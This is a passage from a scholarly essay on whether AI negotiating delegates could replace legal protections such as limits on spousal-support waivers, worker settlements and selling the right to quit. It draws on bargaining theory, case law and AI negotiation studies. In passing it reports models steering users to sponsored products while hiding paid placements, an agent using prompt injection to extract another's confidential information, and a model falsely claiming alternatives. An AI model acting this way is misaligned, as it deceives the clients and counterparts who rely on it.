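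The rule on spousal support is the clearest example here of a protection that good advice cannot remove. A woman of 28 with a well-paid job might give up any future support on the advice of an excellent lawyer, then find herself at 45 too ill to work and married to a rich man. Even if nobody tricked her and her lawyer made no mistake, a court may refuse to enforce the waiver because of how things turned out. The statute expressly provides that having had a lawyer does not by itself make an otherwise unenforceable term enforceable. The legislature seems to have been thinking of the person years later, who has to live on whatever the agreement leaves her.

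This protection makes it harder for couples to plan. In *In re Marriage of Pendleton & Fireman* (2000), both spouses had independent lawyers when they waived spousal support. The California Supreme Court held that state policy did not make such a waiver invalid in itself, but it did not decide whether the spouses' later circumstances could defeat one. Under the current statute they can, but the statute does not specify when. Byrd (2023) wrote that what makes a waiver unconscionable at the time of enforcement remained a mystery. A wealthy person who will marry only with a reliable waiver cannot get one in California, even if the other person is willing and well advised.

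### The conditions for an AI delegate

On an ordinary reading of these laws, an AI system cannot serve as the required adviser. In Britain, the adviser must be a "person" of a listed kind, and a ministerial order can add only other descriptions of person. California's statutes refer to legal counsel. Some other jurisdiction may already allow an AI adviser for a comparable waiver.

Two of the American rules leave room for AI advice. A worker who gives up an age-discrimination claim does not need an adviser, so she may discuss the offer with an AI system before signing. A Californian who gives up property rights without a lawyer must receive a written explanation of those rights, but the statute does not require a lawyer to write it. The person must also sign a document "indicating who provided that information", and a judge might not accept the name of a computer program.

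If a legislature wanted AI delegates to count as independent advisers, it could start from the conditions that human advisers already face. The delegate would have to be competent, loyal to the client and independent of the counterpart. Some person or company would have to answer for its mistakes, and the client would need time to reconsider. Giving both sides equally skilled delegates helps meet the competence condition but does very little to meet the others.

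Loyalty is the most obvious gap. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), by Owens and Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, argues that AI agents should owe the fiduciary duties that the law imposes on human agents. An estate agent, for example, cannot represent both the buyer and the seller of a house. Owens and Law cite a University of Washington and Princeton study of how AI models behave when advertising and company incentives are involved. In most cases the models steered users towards sponsored products, even at twice the price of identical alternatives. They also recommended sponsored payday loans and failed to disclose paid placements.

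Those results are worrying, but they show how models respond to an incentive to favour a sponsor, not that a particular product does so today. Owens and Law also quote Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used the company's AI assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Sparky may have persuaded people to buy more, but people with long shopping lists may also be more likely to open an assistant.

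Muse, Meta's free negotiating assistant, is a harder case than Sparky because it does not belong to the shop. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. The British independence rule excludes only advisers with a tie to the particular employer, so Muse would pass that part of the test for nearly every worker except Meta's own. The same rule would be too narrow for consumer credit, where both the lender and its competitors may advertise with Meta. A client has no easy way to check whether advertising income leads Muse to favour anyone. A rule for free delegates would have to cover payments from any business the delegate might deal with.

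Matching the negotiators' skill creates another problem for independence, because the simplest way to do it is to give both people the same model from the same company. A law firm could not normally act for both sides of a dispute. An AI company could run separate copies that share no information, but it would still determine how both generally behave. It might also earn far more from an employer that settles a thousand claims a year than from a worker who settles one in a lifetime.

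### Negotiating norms and signed mandates

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was asking law firms how lawyers represent clients in negotiations and still respect fair outcomes. NDTV Profit's summary of the report describes work on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust other AI systems. One idea was a digitally signed document verifying the user's instructions and the rules for the agent. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, compares this document to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details rest on unnamed sources.

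European law already has a suitable format for recording an agent's authority. In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025) explains that the European Union's digital identity wallet can carry an official statement that an agent may, for example, spend up to €100 on someone's behalf, and the merchant can verify it before accepting an order. How common this becomes depends on a rollout that was still under way when she wrote.

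A signed mandate helps prove what the client authorised, but it is much less useful for showing whether the delegate tried hard enough for the client.

The interest in fair outcomes could also conflict with loyalty to the client. NDTV Profit mentions an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded books for employees, and the more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone would get one. An employee may be happy with that when trading books, but a dismissed worker would have good reason to object if her delegate gave up part of her settlement to be fair to the employer. Lawyers must not lie to the other side, but they do not normally owe it a good deal. A delegate that followed a more generous norm would need the client's agreement beforehand.

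### Competence, liability and time

Britain lets a union or advice centre vouch in writing for an adviser who is not a lawyer, and this rule might be a model for testing an AI delegate's competence. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers have raised the idea of certifying agents, much as brokers and advisers are licensed by exam, and of testing whether an agent has understood its client. A delegate may know employment law thoroughly and still misjudge whether its client cares more about the money or a good reference. The certifier would also have to be independent, because a developer that certified its own product would be judging its own work.

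Competence also includes resisting manipulation. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. NDTV Profit reports that one agent tried to extract confidential information from another through prompt injection, in which a message contains hidden or misleading instructions. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. One rule would bar a business from designing its online interface in a way likely to impair the assistant's work. That would help against some tricks by the counterpart, but not against a delegate's own mistakes.

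The client needs someone to sue for those mistakes. Rida notes that an AI agent has no legal personality in Europe, so the client has to bring claims against the people and companies behind it. The agent's acts bind the client only within the authority the client gave, unless the agent appeared to the other side to have more. If the agent went beyond clear instructions, the client can usually reject the deal and seek compensation from the provider.

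Bad advice within the agent's authority is harder to deal with. Suppose a worker tells her delegate to settle for any reasonable sum, it misjudges her claim, and she signs away a £40,000 claim for £8,000. The delegate has followed its instructions and the waiver looks valid. Section 203 requires the adviser to carry insurance against this kind of loss. AI delegates could be insured too, but the risk would be unfamiliar to insurers because a single flaw might affect 100,000 clients at once, whereas solicitors seldom all make the same mistake at the same time.

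A negotiator's skill helps least with the legal requirement for time. For premarital agreements signed since 2020, California has required seven days between when a person first sees the final text and when they sign it, whether or not they have a lawyer. An AI negotiator that can close a deal in seconds would still have to hand over the text and wait.

Courts take the waiting period seriously. Justia's *Marriage of Clarke & Akel* summarises a 2018 case in which a man named Matthew drafted a premarital agreement and hired a lawyer for his future wife, but not one for himself. Her lawyer sent them both a revised version stating that each had had more than seven days to review it, and they signed it the next day. Matthew later got out of the agreement, partly because he had not had the seven days. The false statement did not bind him, though oddly this meant the rule protected the person who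 had first proposed the agreement. The case suggests that a court would give little weight to a delegate's log if it recorded a week of reflection that never took place.

A delay may matter even more when a delegate makes the deal. Much of European consumer law protects people around the moment they agree to a contract, but a client who uses a delegate may make her last real decision days earlier, when she sets its spending limit. The European Law Institute's model rules therefore set requirements for the assistant's design and also give the consumer rights she can use after the contract is made. A right to withdraw would let the client review the actual deal. But a week is short, and would not have helped the woman in the example who fell ill seventeen years after signing.

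Rida also rejects the idea that courts should expect more of consumers because they have an AI assistant. She thinks courts should keep a human standard and look at how companies designed the tool and the interface. If legislators follow her, clients would not lose any protection merely by having a delegate.

### When an imperfect delegate is better than no adviser

Supporters of AI delegates can reply that these conditions compare delegates with an ideal adviser, when the real alternative is often no adviser. Sun Bonds signed after listening to her future husband's lawyers. A delegate could have told her in Swedish the night before that she was about to give up her share of everything he would earn during the marriage, and even a mediocre one would probably have done so. According to NDTV Profit, Vaccaro says these tools could bring professional expertise to people who cannot afford a negotiator,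 but she warns that the gap will widen if the best systems go mainly to the rich.

The reply is good wherever people can already bind themselves without advice. An American worker who gives up an age-discrimination claim without seeing a lawyer generally loses the claim if the employer has met the other requirements. If she consults a delegate first, she can avoid some mistakes without giving up any protection. The same is true of a Californian who signs away property rights without a lawyer.

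The case for replacing legal limits with equally skilled AI negotiators is much weaker where a promise made without advice has no effect. A British worker who signs a private settlement without an adviser can still go to a tribunal, and a Californian who gives up spousal support without a lawyer can still ask for it. If an AI delegate counted as the adviser, promises that are now unenforceable would become binding, so a poor delegate could leave its client worse off than having none.

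How good the delegate would have to be depends on what the client stands to lose. Suppose employers offer settlements to 100 workers. The offer is worth £2,000 more than the claim for 70 workers and £6,000 less for the other 30. If no waiver could bind anyone and employers therefore made no offers, the workers would neither gain nor lose. If waivers bind and everybody signs, the 70 gain £140,000 in total and the 30 lose £180,000. A delegate that never discourages a good settlement would only need to prevent seven of the 30 bad ones for the workers to gain overall.

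If each bad waiver cost the worker £60,000, the delegate would have to catch 28 of the 30. On these numbers, an ordinary delegate might be good enough to settle a modest claim about something that has already happened, but nowhere near good enough for a promise that could ruin someone.

A delegate can also be useful without counting as the adviser. Section 203 does not prevent a British worker from asking an AI system to explain the draft, estimate the value of the claim and prepare questions for the solicitor. If the system makes a mistake, the solicitor, who is insured, still has a chance to notice it before the waiver takes effect.

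## AI bargaining experiments with equal skill and unequal need

Even an AI delegate that met every condition for an independent adviser would still bargain from its client's position. A tenant who must find 2,000 by Friday can less easily refuse a deal than a lender with hundreds of other applicants, and her delegate cannot change that by arguing well. Bargaining theory gives an idea of how much this matters when skill is equal, and several recent experiments with AI negotiators test parts of it.

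### The wage that equal skill produces

Much of the theory goes back to John Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating two parties alike if their positions are alike. He proved that only one division meets them all, the one that makes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. Later economists dropped the requirement of equal treatment and gave each party's gain a weight, which can stand for bargaining skill. For a wage w, the weighted Nash solution maximises

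(w − d_w)^a × (V − w − d_e)^(1 − a)

where V is the value of the job, d_w and d_e are the fallbacks of the worker and the employer, and a is the worker's skill weight, between 0 and 1. At the maximum the two gains stand in the ratio a to 1 − a, so the wage is

w = d_w + a(V − d_w − d_e)

This is the same sum as in the earlier example of the worker and the firm, with the worker's share now written as a. For a job worth 1,000 it gives these wages:

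| Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Worker's skill weight | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.5 | 600 |
| 0 | 600 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0 | 600 | 1 | 400 |

A worker with 200 to fall back on gains another 200 when her delegate becomes as good as the employer's. A worker with no fallback, whose employer could make 600 without her, gets only 200 from an equally good delegate. If her delegate captured the entire gain from the deal, she would get 400, the same amount the first worker got with a poor delegate.

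The formula may exaggerate the effect of fallbacks. It assumes each party has its fallback while they disagree, as with savings or income from other customers. Some fallbacks are available only to someone who ends the talks, and then a threat to leave is believable only if leaving is better than staying. Under this rule, two equally skilled parties would start from an even split of the 1,000. A worker's fallback of 200 would make no difference, because she would never give up 500 to take it. An employer with a fallback of 600 would insist on 600, leaving the worker 400 instead of the formula's 200. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both rules on human bargainers in "An Outside Option Experiment" (1989), and the second rule fitted the results better.

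A worker's second job offer may therefore help her less than the formula suggests, while the money she lives on during the talks may matter more. A worker who cannot pay next week's rent loses more from each day of negotiation than the employer does.

### Impatience between equally skilled negotiators

Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 describes how such a difference affects the outcome. Two parties take turns making offers, and each delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. A party with a patience of 0.4 would as soon have 40 now as 100 in the next round. If a party with a patience of 0.9 makes the first offer to that impatient party, it gets

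(1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4)

or about 94% of the gain. If the impatient party makes the first offer instead, the patient one still gets about 84%. Both parties in the model reason perfectly, so going first helps a little, but most of the advantage comes from being able to wait.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested a more complicated version with nine AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 2,160 negotiations, a buyer and a seller run by the same model had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Both knew how patient the other was, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods would be. If both sides had bargained fully rationally, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would have received about 13% of the gain, but the AI buyers got 40.2%. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller would have received about 91%, but the AI buyers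 got 70.9%.

This is the best evidence available on equal skill and unequal need, and it supports both sides of the question. Patience changed the buyer's share by about 30 percentage points even though the same model played both buyer and seller. The effect was smaller than the 78 points that theory predicts because all nine models drifted towards an even split. If real delegates behaved the same way, a needy client would do better than theory predicts.

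I would not expect a lender to keep using a delegate that gives away money to be even-handed. Nothing obliges it to, and Liang and Xu advise firms to choose models whose bargaining habits suit their aims. The effect of patience was also less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion.

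AI delegates might also reduce the harm from waiting by bargaining faster. A round between two of them takes seconds, so ten rounds would end long before anyone's rent was due. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can instruct its delegate to be more or less patient than the firm's actual cost of delay would justify. A tenant could likewise tell her delegate to bargain as if she could wait all year. This would help against a counterpart that knew nothing about her, but a lender that had seen her bank statements could put pressure on her by not replying for several days.

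The experiment did not test unequal fallbacks, since both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

### Weak positions described in words

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried more directly to give AI negotiators strong and weak positions. Their negotiators haggled over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so any price in between left both better off. The instructions described a weak buyer as a family with new children in a small apartment and no other house in view, and a weak seller as wanting to get rid of the property in a recession. Strong buyers had several similar houses to choose from, and strong sellers had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry.

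The researchers used four small OpenAI models, and these are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had details of the house and of nearby sales:

| Model | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 230.0 | 233.8 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
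| o4-mini | 235.0 | 233.8 | 226.3 | 235.0 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini charged a weak buyer more than a strong one. With o4-mini, a seller desperate to sell got almost $9,000 more than one who could wait. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored their bargaining position, which is a fair reading of these numbers.

These results do not show that need stops mattering once both sides have an AI delegate. The weak buyer could still pay at most $235,000, and the weak seller still wanted at least $225,000. If those limits already reflected each side's alternatives, Nash's formula with equal skill would give $230,000 whatever the family's housing troubles. Those troubles could matter only through impatience, which the instructions did not quantify. When Liang and Xu gave newer models explicit numbers for patience, the outcomes changed.

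Shah and colleagues state that each model negotiated with itself in their 100 basic runs per model. They also report the runs with strong and weak positions under one model's name, but do not repeat that both sides used that model. Those runs are at most weak evidence about equally skilled negotiators, partly because the models were small even for their time.

In the basic runs, o4-mini falsely claimed to have an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for human negotiators. This kind of bluff may get a better price for a client with no alternatives, but an equally skilled counterpart could ask for proof. The client might also face a misrepresentation claim if she signed a contract obtained by the lie.

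### The same model on both sides

Giving both parties the same model does not reliably match their skill, because a model can be much better in one role than in the other. In the basic runs by Shah and colleagues, human pairs settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits, while two copies of GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer got an average of 37.9% of the gain when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself and 91.4% when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did, with the same patience settings for both models.

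A model's bargaining results can also depend on its role. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models each negotiated prices with a scripted simulator. Each model played 1,800 rounds, half as buyer and half as seller, against simulators that ranged from candid to hostile. Among the deals that closed, 12 of the 13 models captured a larger share of the gain as seller than as buyer. The median difference was 3.7 percentage points, but for Claude Opus 4.7 it was 13.6. Only GPT-4o-mini did better as buyer.

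TERMS-Bench cannot show what happens when skill is matched, because the models never played each other. In its tests, however, Claude Opus 4.7 drove a harder bargain when selling than when buying, so a tenant and a landlord who both used it might not have equal delegates. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from the models' habits or from the way the test limited prices. The models also closed slightly fewer deals as sellers, and someone who badly needs a deal might gladly give up a few points of price to reduce the risk of getting none.

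The test also included a small check on time pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 73.8% of the available gain when the simulator was under more time pressure and 68.9% when Claude was. Switching which side was under more pressure made no difference for GPT-4o-mini, which did poorly either way. Both sides again had fallbacks of zero.

A regulator who wanted matched skill would therefore have to test models separately in each role and probably for each type of contract. A delegate's skill at buying cars is weak evidence of how well it would negotiate for someone selling her labour. Experiments that set stronger models against weaker ones don't solve this problem, because a model's rank can also depend on its role.

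### Knowing what the other side needs

A counterpart that knows a client's need can do the client more harm than one that has to guess. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether AI negotiators can use such knowledge in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. In some runs, the researchers told one side which terms the other cared about most. In all the main experiments, the same model, Qwen3-235B, played both buyer and seller, and each condition had 100 trials.

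Giving the information only to the seller helped the buyer. On a scale from 0, the worst acceptable deal, to 1, the best possible deal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller understood the information well enough, and its recorded reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but it tended to give buyers what they wanted without demanding anything in return.

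*Used Car Salesbots? (2026)* reports a similar result for five models. The side without the relevant information finished ahead, whether it was the buyer or the seller. When only the seller had the information, the buyer's lead was 41% of the available gain with Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% with GPT-5.5.

For now, a lender's delegate that discovers a borrower's troubles may respond by being too accommodating. This helps the borrower, but it is a weak basis for law. Zhang and colleagues found that more exact information can make a large difference. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a correct estimate of the simulator's hidden limits, urgency and attitude, the model closed only 1% of the gap between its own results and those of a reference strategy. When they revealed the actual values, it outperformed the reference strategy. A lender may gain little from knowing that a borrower is anxious, but might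 take nearly all she can pay if it knows her maximum.

The car experiment matched the models and varied their information, but it did not make one side needier. The clearest test would use the same model on both sides, try each role in turn, and give one party a worse alternative that changed which offers it could realistically refuse. None of these studies did this. Their results are consistent with the argument from unequal fallbacks but do not prove it.

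### When need leads to a harsh term

All this evidence concerns how parties divide a gain. Need can also lead people to restrict their own future, even with excellent advice. Suppose a loan that would save a woman from eviction is worth 5,000 to her after ordinary interest. The lender insists that she waive bankruptcy discharge, and the waiver has a one-in-ten chance of costing her 30,000, or 3,000 on average. Signing would leave her 2,000 better off on average, so a competent delegate that went by averages would tell her to sign. If her brother offered a loan without the waiver that was worth only 1,000 less to her, the same delegate would tell her to refuse the lender's.

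Supporters of the replacement argument have a good answer to this example. Suppose the waiver is worth only 1,000 to the lender. Two skilled delegates should notice that it costs the borrower more than that. They could drop it and raise the interest by 2,000, which would leave both sides 1,000 better off. The borrower would still pay for her weak position through higher interest, but she would keep her right to discharge. In general, equally skilled negotiators have no reason to agree on a harsh term that destroys more value than it creates.

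That answer fails when the borrower has nothing else to offer. Extra interest is worth 2,000 to the lender only if the borrower pays it, and a lender that expects her to go bankrupt won't count on that. Her future freedom may be the only thing she owns that the lender wants. This is probably why severe self-binding has often accompanied poverty, since people with savings or property can pay in some other way.

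It also fails if the delegates don't find the better trade, and the car experiment suggests that current models often miss such trades. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost nothing in return, since the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each negotiator state, before every offer, what it would give and what it would take in exchange. The deals became no more efficient, and among fully informed negotiators the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%.

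Banning the waiver would have different effects in these two cases. If the delegates had overlooked a better trade, the ban would push them towards it. For example, if the lender accepted 1,000 of extra interest instead of the waiver, the borrower would gain 4,000 from the loan rather than 2,000. But if she had nothing else to offer, the lender might refuse to lend, and she would gain nothing. With these numbers, the ban helps such borrowers on average only if more than half of them still get loans, setting aside effects on other people and the borrowers' own later regrets.

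### Whether a hard bargain is exploitation

Some people would object to the needy borrower's contract even if it left her 2,000 better off. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is the best-known philosophical account of how a deal can exploit someone who gains from it. To judge whether a price was fair, Wertheimer compared it with the price a competitive market would have produced, where nobody could take advantage of one person's special vulnerability. He did not think fairness required an equal split of the gain. A patient whose life a surgeon saves gains far more than the surgeon does, but that doesn't mean the patient has exploited the surgeon.

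An English salvage case from 1903, *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, shows the sort of advantage he had in mind. A ship was in danger of colliding with another, and the master of a tug offered to help for "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but the court refused to enforce the price and awarded the tug £200. A brilliant negotiator might have talked the price down a little, but could not have refused the tug's help.

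Under Wertheimer's test, a wage can be exploitative even if two equally skilled delegates agreed on it. Suppose the worker with no fallback has to stay near her sick father, where no other firm is within reach, and her employer could make 600 without her by hiring somebody equally good for 400. With equal skill, she gets 200 under Nash's formula. That is half of what the employer would pay her replacement, and the difference comes entirely from her inability to work elsewhere. But if everyone in the region were equally desperate and 200 were the going rate, the same wage would not count as exploitative under the test. Many people will think this is too lenient on the employer.

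A serious objection to blaming the employer in either case is that the employer didn't make the father ill and had no duty to hire anyone. The worker agreed to the 200 and is better off with it than with nothing. It does seem odd to condemn a firm that offers a bad job but not one that offers no job. The objection rests on what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, that if it is permissible not to deal with someone, then a deal that benefits them and has their consent cannot be morally worse than no deal.

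One reply is that being free not to do something does not make one free to do it however one likes. Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) describes a case in which two children are under a collapsing building. A passer-by could save one or both, but would lose the use of his arms either way. He may be entitled to walk on, but if he accepts that sacrifice, he ought to save both. Saving only one seems wrong, even though it is better for the children than walking on.

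The reply shows that the nonworseness claim is not always true. It is less convincing about wages, because the rescuer can save the second child without any extra sacrifice, whereas raising the wage from 200 to 400 costs the employer exactly what the worker gains. How much of its advantage the employer must give up depends on a theory of fair prices, and Horton's example does not provide one for people who reject Wertheimer's market test.

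A legislator does not have to settle this. Wertheimer treated the wrongness of a deal and the case for state interference as separate questions, because banning an unfair deal can leave the weaker party with no deal. Conversely, if most lenders would go on lending without the waiver, banning it could help borrowers even if no lender had done wrong by asking for it.

### Income support instead of bans

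If the problem is that one side has nothing to fall back on, the direct remedy is to give it something. Banning a harsh term leaves a poor borrower just as poor and removes one of the few things she could trade. Income support improves her position in every negotiation, including those no legislator has considered. It is clearly the better remedy for someone with nothing to offer but the waiver, since a ban may just prevent her from getting the loan.

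The effect of state support on the wage depends on whether the support ends when the worker takes the job. In the example where equal skill gave a wage of 200, suppose the state pays an unemployment benefit of 200 that stops once she is employed. Her fallback rises to 200 and her wage to 300, and the benefit costs the state nothing while she is working. If the state instead pays her 200 whether she works or not, the formula leaves her wage at 200, because she keeps the payment if she takes the job. She then has 400 altogether, with the extra 200 coming from the state. In practice, an unconditional payment would probably raise the wage a little too, by making her less desperate to settle, but the formula leaves this out because it assumes an extra pound is worth the same to her however much she has.

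No benefit can push this employer's offer above 400, since it makes 600 without her.

Income support is a strong answer to the argument from unequal fallbacks, but only where it exists. Blaming the welfare system doesn't protect a borrower without such support from the contract she is offered. A legislature can also ban a clause at little public cost even when it would never vote for higher benefits. This is a practical reason for some bans, and it would weaken if support became generous.

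Generous support would still need a limit on self-binding to protect it. The American Social Security Act forbids people to sign over their future benefits. Without such a rule, a pensioner could sell the next ten years of payments for cash to cover a bill. If the bill were urgent enough, a skilled and loyal delegate might advise her to do it, and by next year she would again have nothing to fall back on.

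Money is also a poor substitute for some alternatives. If a worker's visa ties her to one employer, a benefit cheque does not allow her to work for another, and the right to quit gives her little leverage if she would then have to leave the country.

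## The right to quit a job, and why workers may not sell it

American law gives every worker the right to quit and lets nobody sell it, even for a good price, though the right is worth most to workers who have somewhere else to go. The Supreme Court settled this in cases about labourers who had taken small advances on their wages. Its main reason was that working conditions suffer when people cannot leave, which would apply even to workers who had bargained well.

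### Forced labour for debt

On 26 December 1907 Lonzo Bailey agreed to work for the Riverside Company in Alabama for a year at $12 a month. He took $15 in advance, which the company was to deduct from his wages at $1.25 a month over the year. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the money.

Alabama made it a crime to take such an advance with intent to defraud the employer. Prosecutors had found intent hard to prove, so the legislature made leaving without good cause and without repaying enough evidence of it. Alabama's courts did not let Bailey rebut that evidence by testifying about what he had privately intended. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labour if he failed to pay the fine and costs.

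In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the statute in effect made it a crime to quit while in debt. This was a form of peonage, compulsory service to pay a debt, which Congress had outlawed in 1867. Bailey had agreed to do the work, but forced service would be "not less involuntary because of the original agreement". The company could still sue him for its loss.

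Justice Holmes dissented. According to Justia's notes on the peonage cases, he thought the Thirteenth Amendment allowed a state to punish breach of contract as a crime. He thought a fine merely gave Bailey a stronger motive to do what he had already promised. Forbidding such punishment does have a real drawback, because an employer who cannot hold a labourer to his work has less reason to advance him $15.

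Bailey was Black, and the Court expressly set that fact aside. Zatz's *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom* nonetheless treats the decision as a case about race as well as labour and contract.

Florida had a similar statute and kept re-enacting it after courts had rejected such laws. In 1943 a judge there fined a labourer named Pollock $100 for taking a $5 advance and not working it off. If he did not pay, he would spend sixty days in jail. Pollock could not read, had no lawyer and pleaded guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the statute in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). It said that every such case to reach it had involved a poor and illiterate labourer, a small wage and a very small advance.

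A good delegate could have helped these men a great deal by reading the contract to them, finding a better employer or borrowing the $5 elsewhere. But the Court based the rule on what happens when workers cannot leave, not on the labourers' ignorance. Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's general defence against long hours, low pay and bad treatment is the right to change employers. If the employer can make him stay, the worker has no power to obtain better conditions and the employer has no reason to offer them. Conditions then get worse for other workers too, because they compete with people who cannot leave. For these reasons the state may not command servitude "even if it was voluntarily contracted for".

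*Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor* (Pope, 2010) calls this the Pollock Principle and proposes it as a standard for judging other labour rights under the Thirteenth Amendment.

The Court's example of the Maine lumber camps shows which part of the problem a delegate could solve. Employment agents in Boston told recruits that the camps were a few miles from a town. The men had to walk as far as 60 or 70 miles into the forest, where they stayed for months. So many left that the lumber companies obtained a law in 1907 making it a crime to leave, with intent to defraud, before working off the cost of transport and supplies. Local judges seldom asked about intent. Foremen used the threat of arrest to keep men at work, and the jail in one lumber county filled up.

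A delegate with a map would have exposed the lie about the town, but it could not have known in October how the foreman would behave in January. No contract can list everything that makes a job bearable. The worker's ability to leave gives the employer a reason to behave decently in ways the contract doesn't cover. The delegate could keep negotiating through the winter, but quitting was the worker's fallback in Nash's formula, and once he had sold the right to quit, even an excellent negotiator would have little to bargain with.

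### The singer and the injunction

When no debt or crime is involved, courts apply the milder rule against ordering an employee back to work. The best-known partial exception is the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852).

Johanna Wagner, a German opera singer, had agreed to sing at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London two nights a week for three months and not to sing elsewhere. Frederick Gye of Covent Garden then offered her more money. In April 1852 The Spectator reported that Lumley had asked a judge to stop her from singing for Gye and her father from permitting it. Lumley got his injunction, and the Lord Chancellor upheld it on appeal. The Lord Chancellor admitted that he could not make Wagner sing for Lumley, but he could hold her to her promise not to sing for anyone else. He thought this might lead her to keep the rest of the bargain.

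The method failed, at least that season, but it worked on Bette Davis. In 1936 she left Warner Brothers because she disliked the films it gave her, and an English court barred her from acting for other studios. The judge reasoned that she could still earn a living in some other way, but she went back to Warner Brothers.

Forbidding someone to work elsewhere differs little from compelling her to stay when she needs other work to earn her living. Courts have kept the exception tolerable mainly by confining it to people with unusual talents, who can usually demand good terms and often have savings to live on until the contract ends. An injunction that kept Bailey off every other farm in Alabama would have come much closer to sending him back to Riverside.

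### A refusal that the employer believes

If the law let workers sell the right to quit, a worker's skilled AI negotiator could refuse to sell it, but the employer may not believe the refusal is final.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in a negotiation, because a negotiator who visibly cannot give way may do better than a clever one who can. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $20,000 in total, so he would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell at all has to accept that price.

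Being unable to make a commitment can also protect someone. Schelling (1980) gives the secret ballot as an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot prove that he obeyed a threat, so threatening him is pointless. For the same reason, nobody can safely buy his vote. Secrecy must be compulsory for this to work. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a landlord could demand to see them and take refusal as a sign of disobedience.

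The ban on selling the right to quit works in much the same way. An employer gains nothing by demanding a promise that no court will enforce, and the worker does not have to persuade anyone that she would refuse to make it.

Suppose a legislature repeals the ban on waiving the right to quit. A job is worth 150 to a worker, and the right to quit is worth another 40. Her delegate announces that she will never waive the right. The employer's equally skilled delegate can work out that she would rather have the job without the right, worth 150, than keep the right and have no job, worth 40, so her refusal looks like a bluff. The employer may be bluffing too if it badly needs someone by Monday, and a good delegate might discover that. But the worker now has to bargain for a right that the law used to guarantee.

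Schelling's work also suggests a reply. He noted that an agent can make a commitment believable if its instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. An AI delegate might do this well. Its developer could publish a version that accepts any term except a waiver of the right to quit, and a signed mandate could prove to the employer that the worker was using that version.

This is probably the most promising way for a delegate to replace the ban, because it supplies the missing commitment privately. But it works only if the worker cannot dismiss the delegate and sign the waiver herself, which the employer has a strong incentive to suggest. The employer could also adopt a delegate that never hires without a waiver. Neither delegate could then give way, and there would be no deal, a danger that Schelling saw in all such tactics. Even if the employer believes that this worker will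 never give way, it may be able to hire another applicant instead.

### The waiver race

Suppose two equally qualified workers apply for the job worth 150, and the right to quit is worth 40 to each. The employer hires whoever waives the right. If both applicants keep it or both waive it, the employer chooses between them by tossing a coin. To keep the sums simple, assume that an applicant signs the waiver before the employer chooses, and so loses the right whether or not she gets this job. The expected results are:

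| | Second worker keeps the right | Second worker waives it |
|---|---|---|
| **First worker keeps the right** | 115 each | First gets 40, second gets 150 |
| **First worker waives it** | First gets 150, second gets 40 | 75 each |

The 115 is 75, half of 150, plus 40 for the right. The first worker does better by waiving her right whether the second keeps hers (150 instead of 115) or waives it (75 instead of 40). The same is true for the second worker, so both delegates advise a waiver, and each client ends up with 75 instead of 115.

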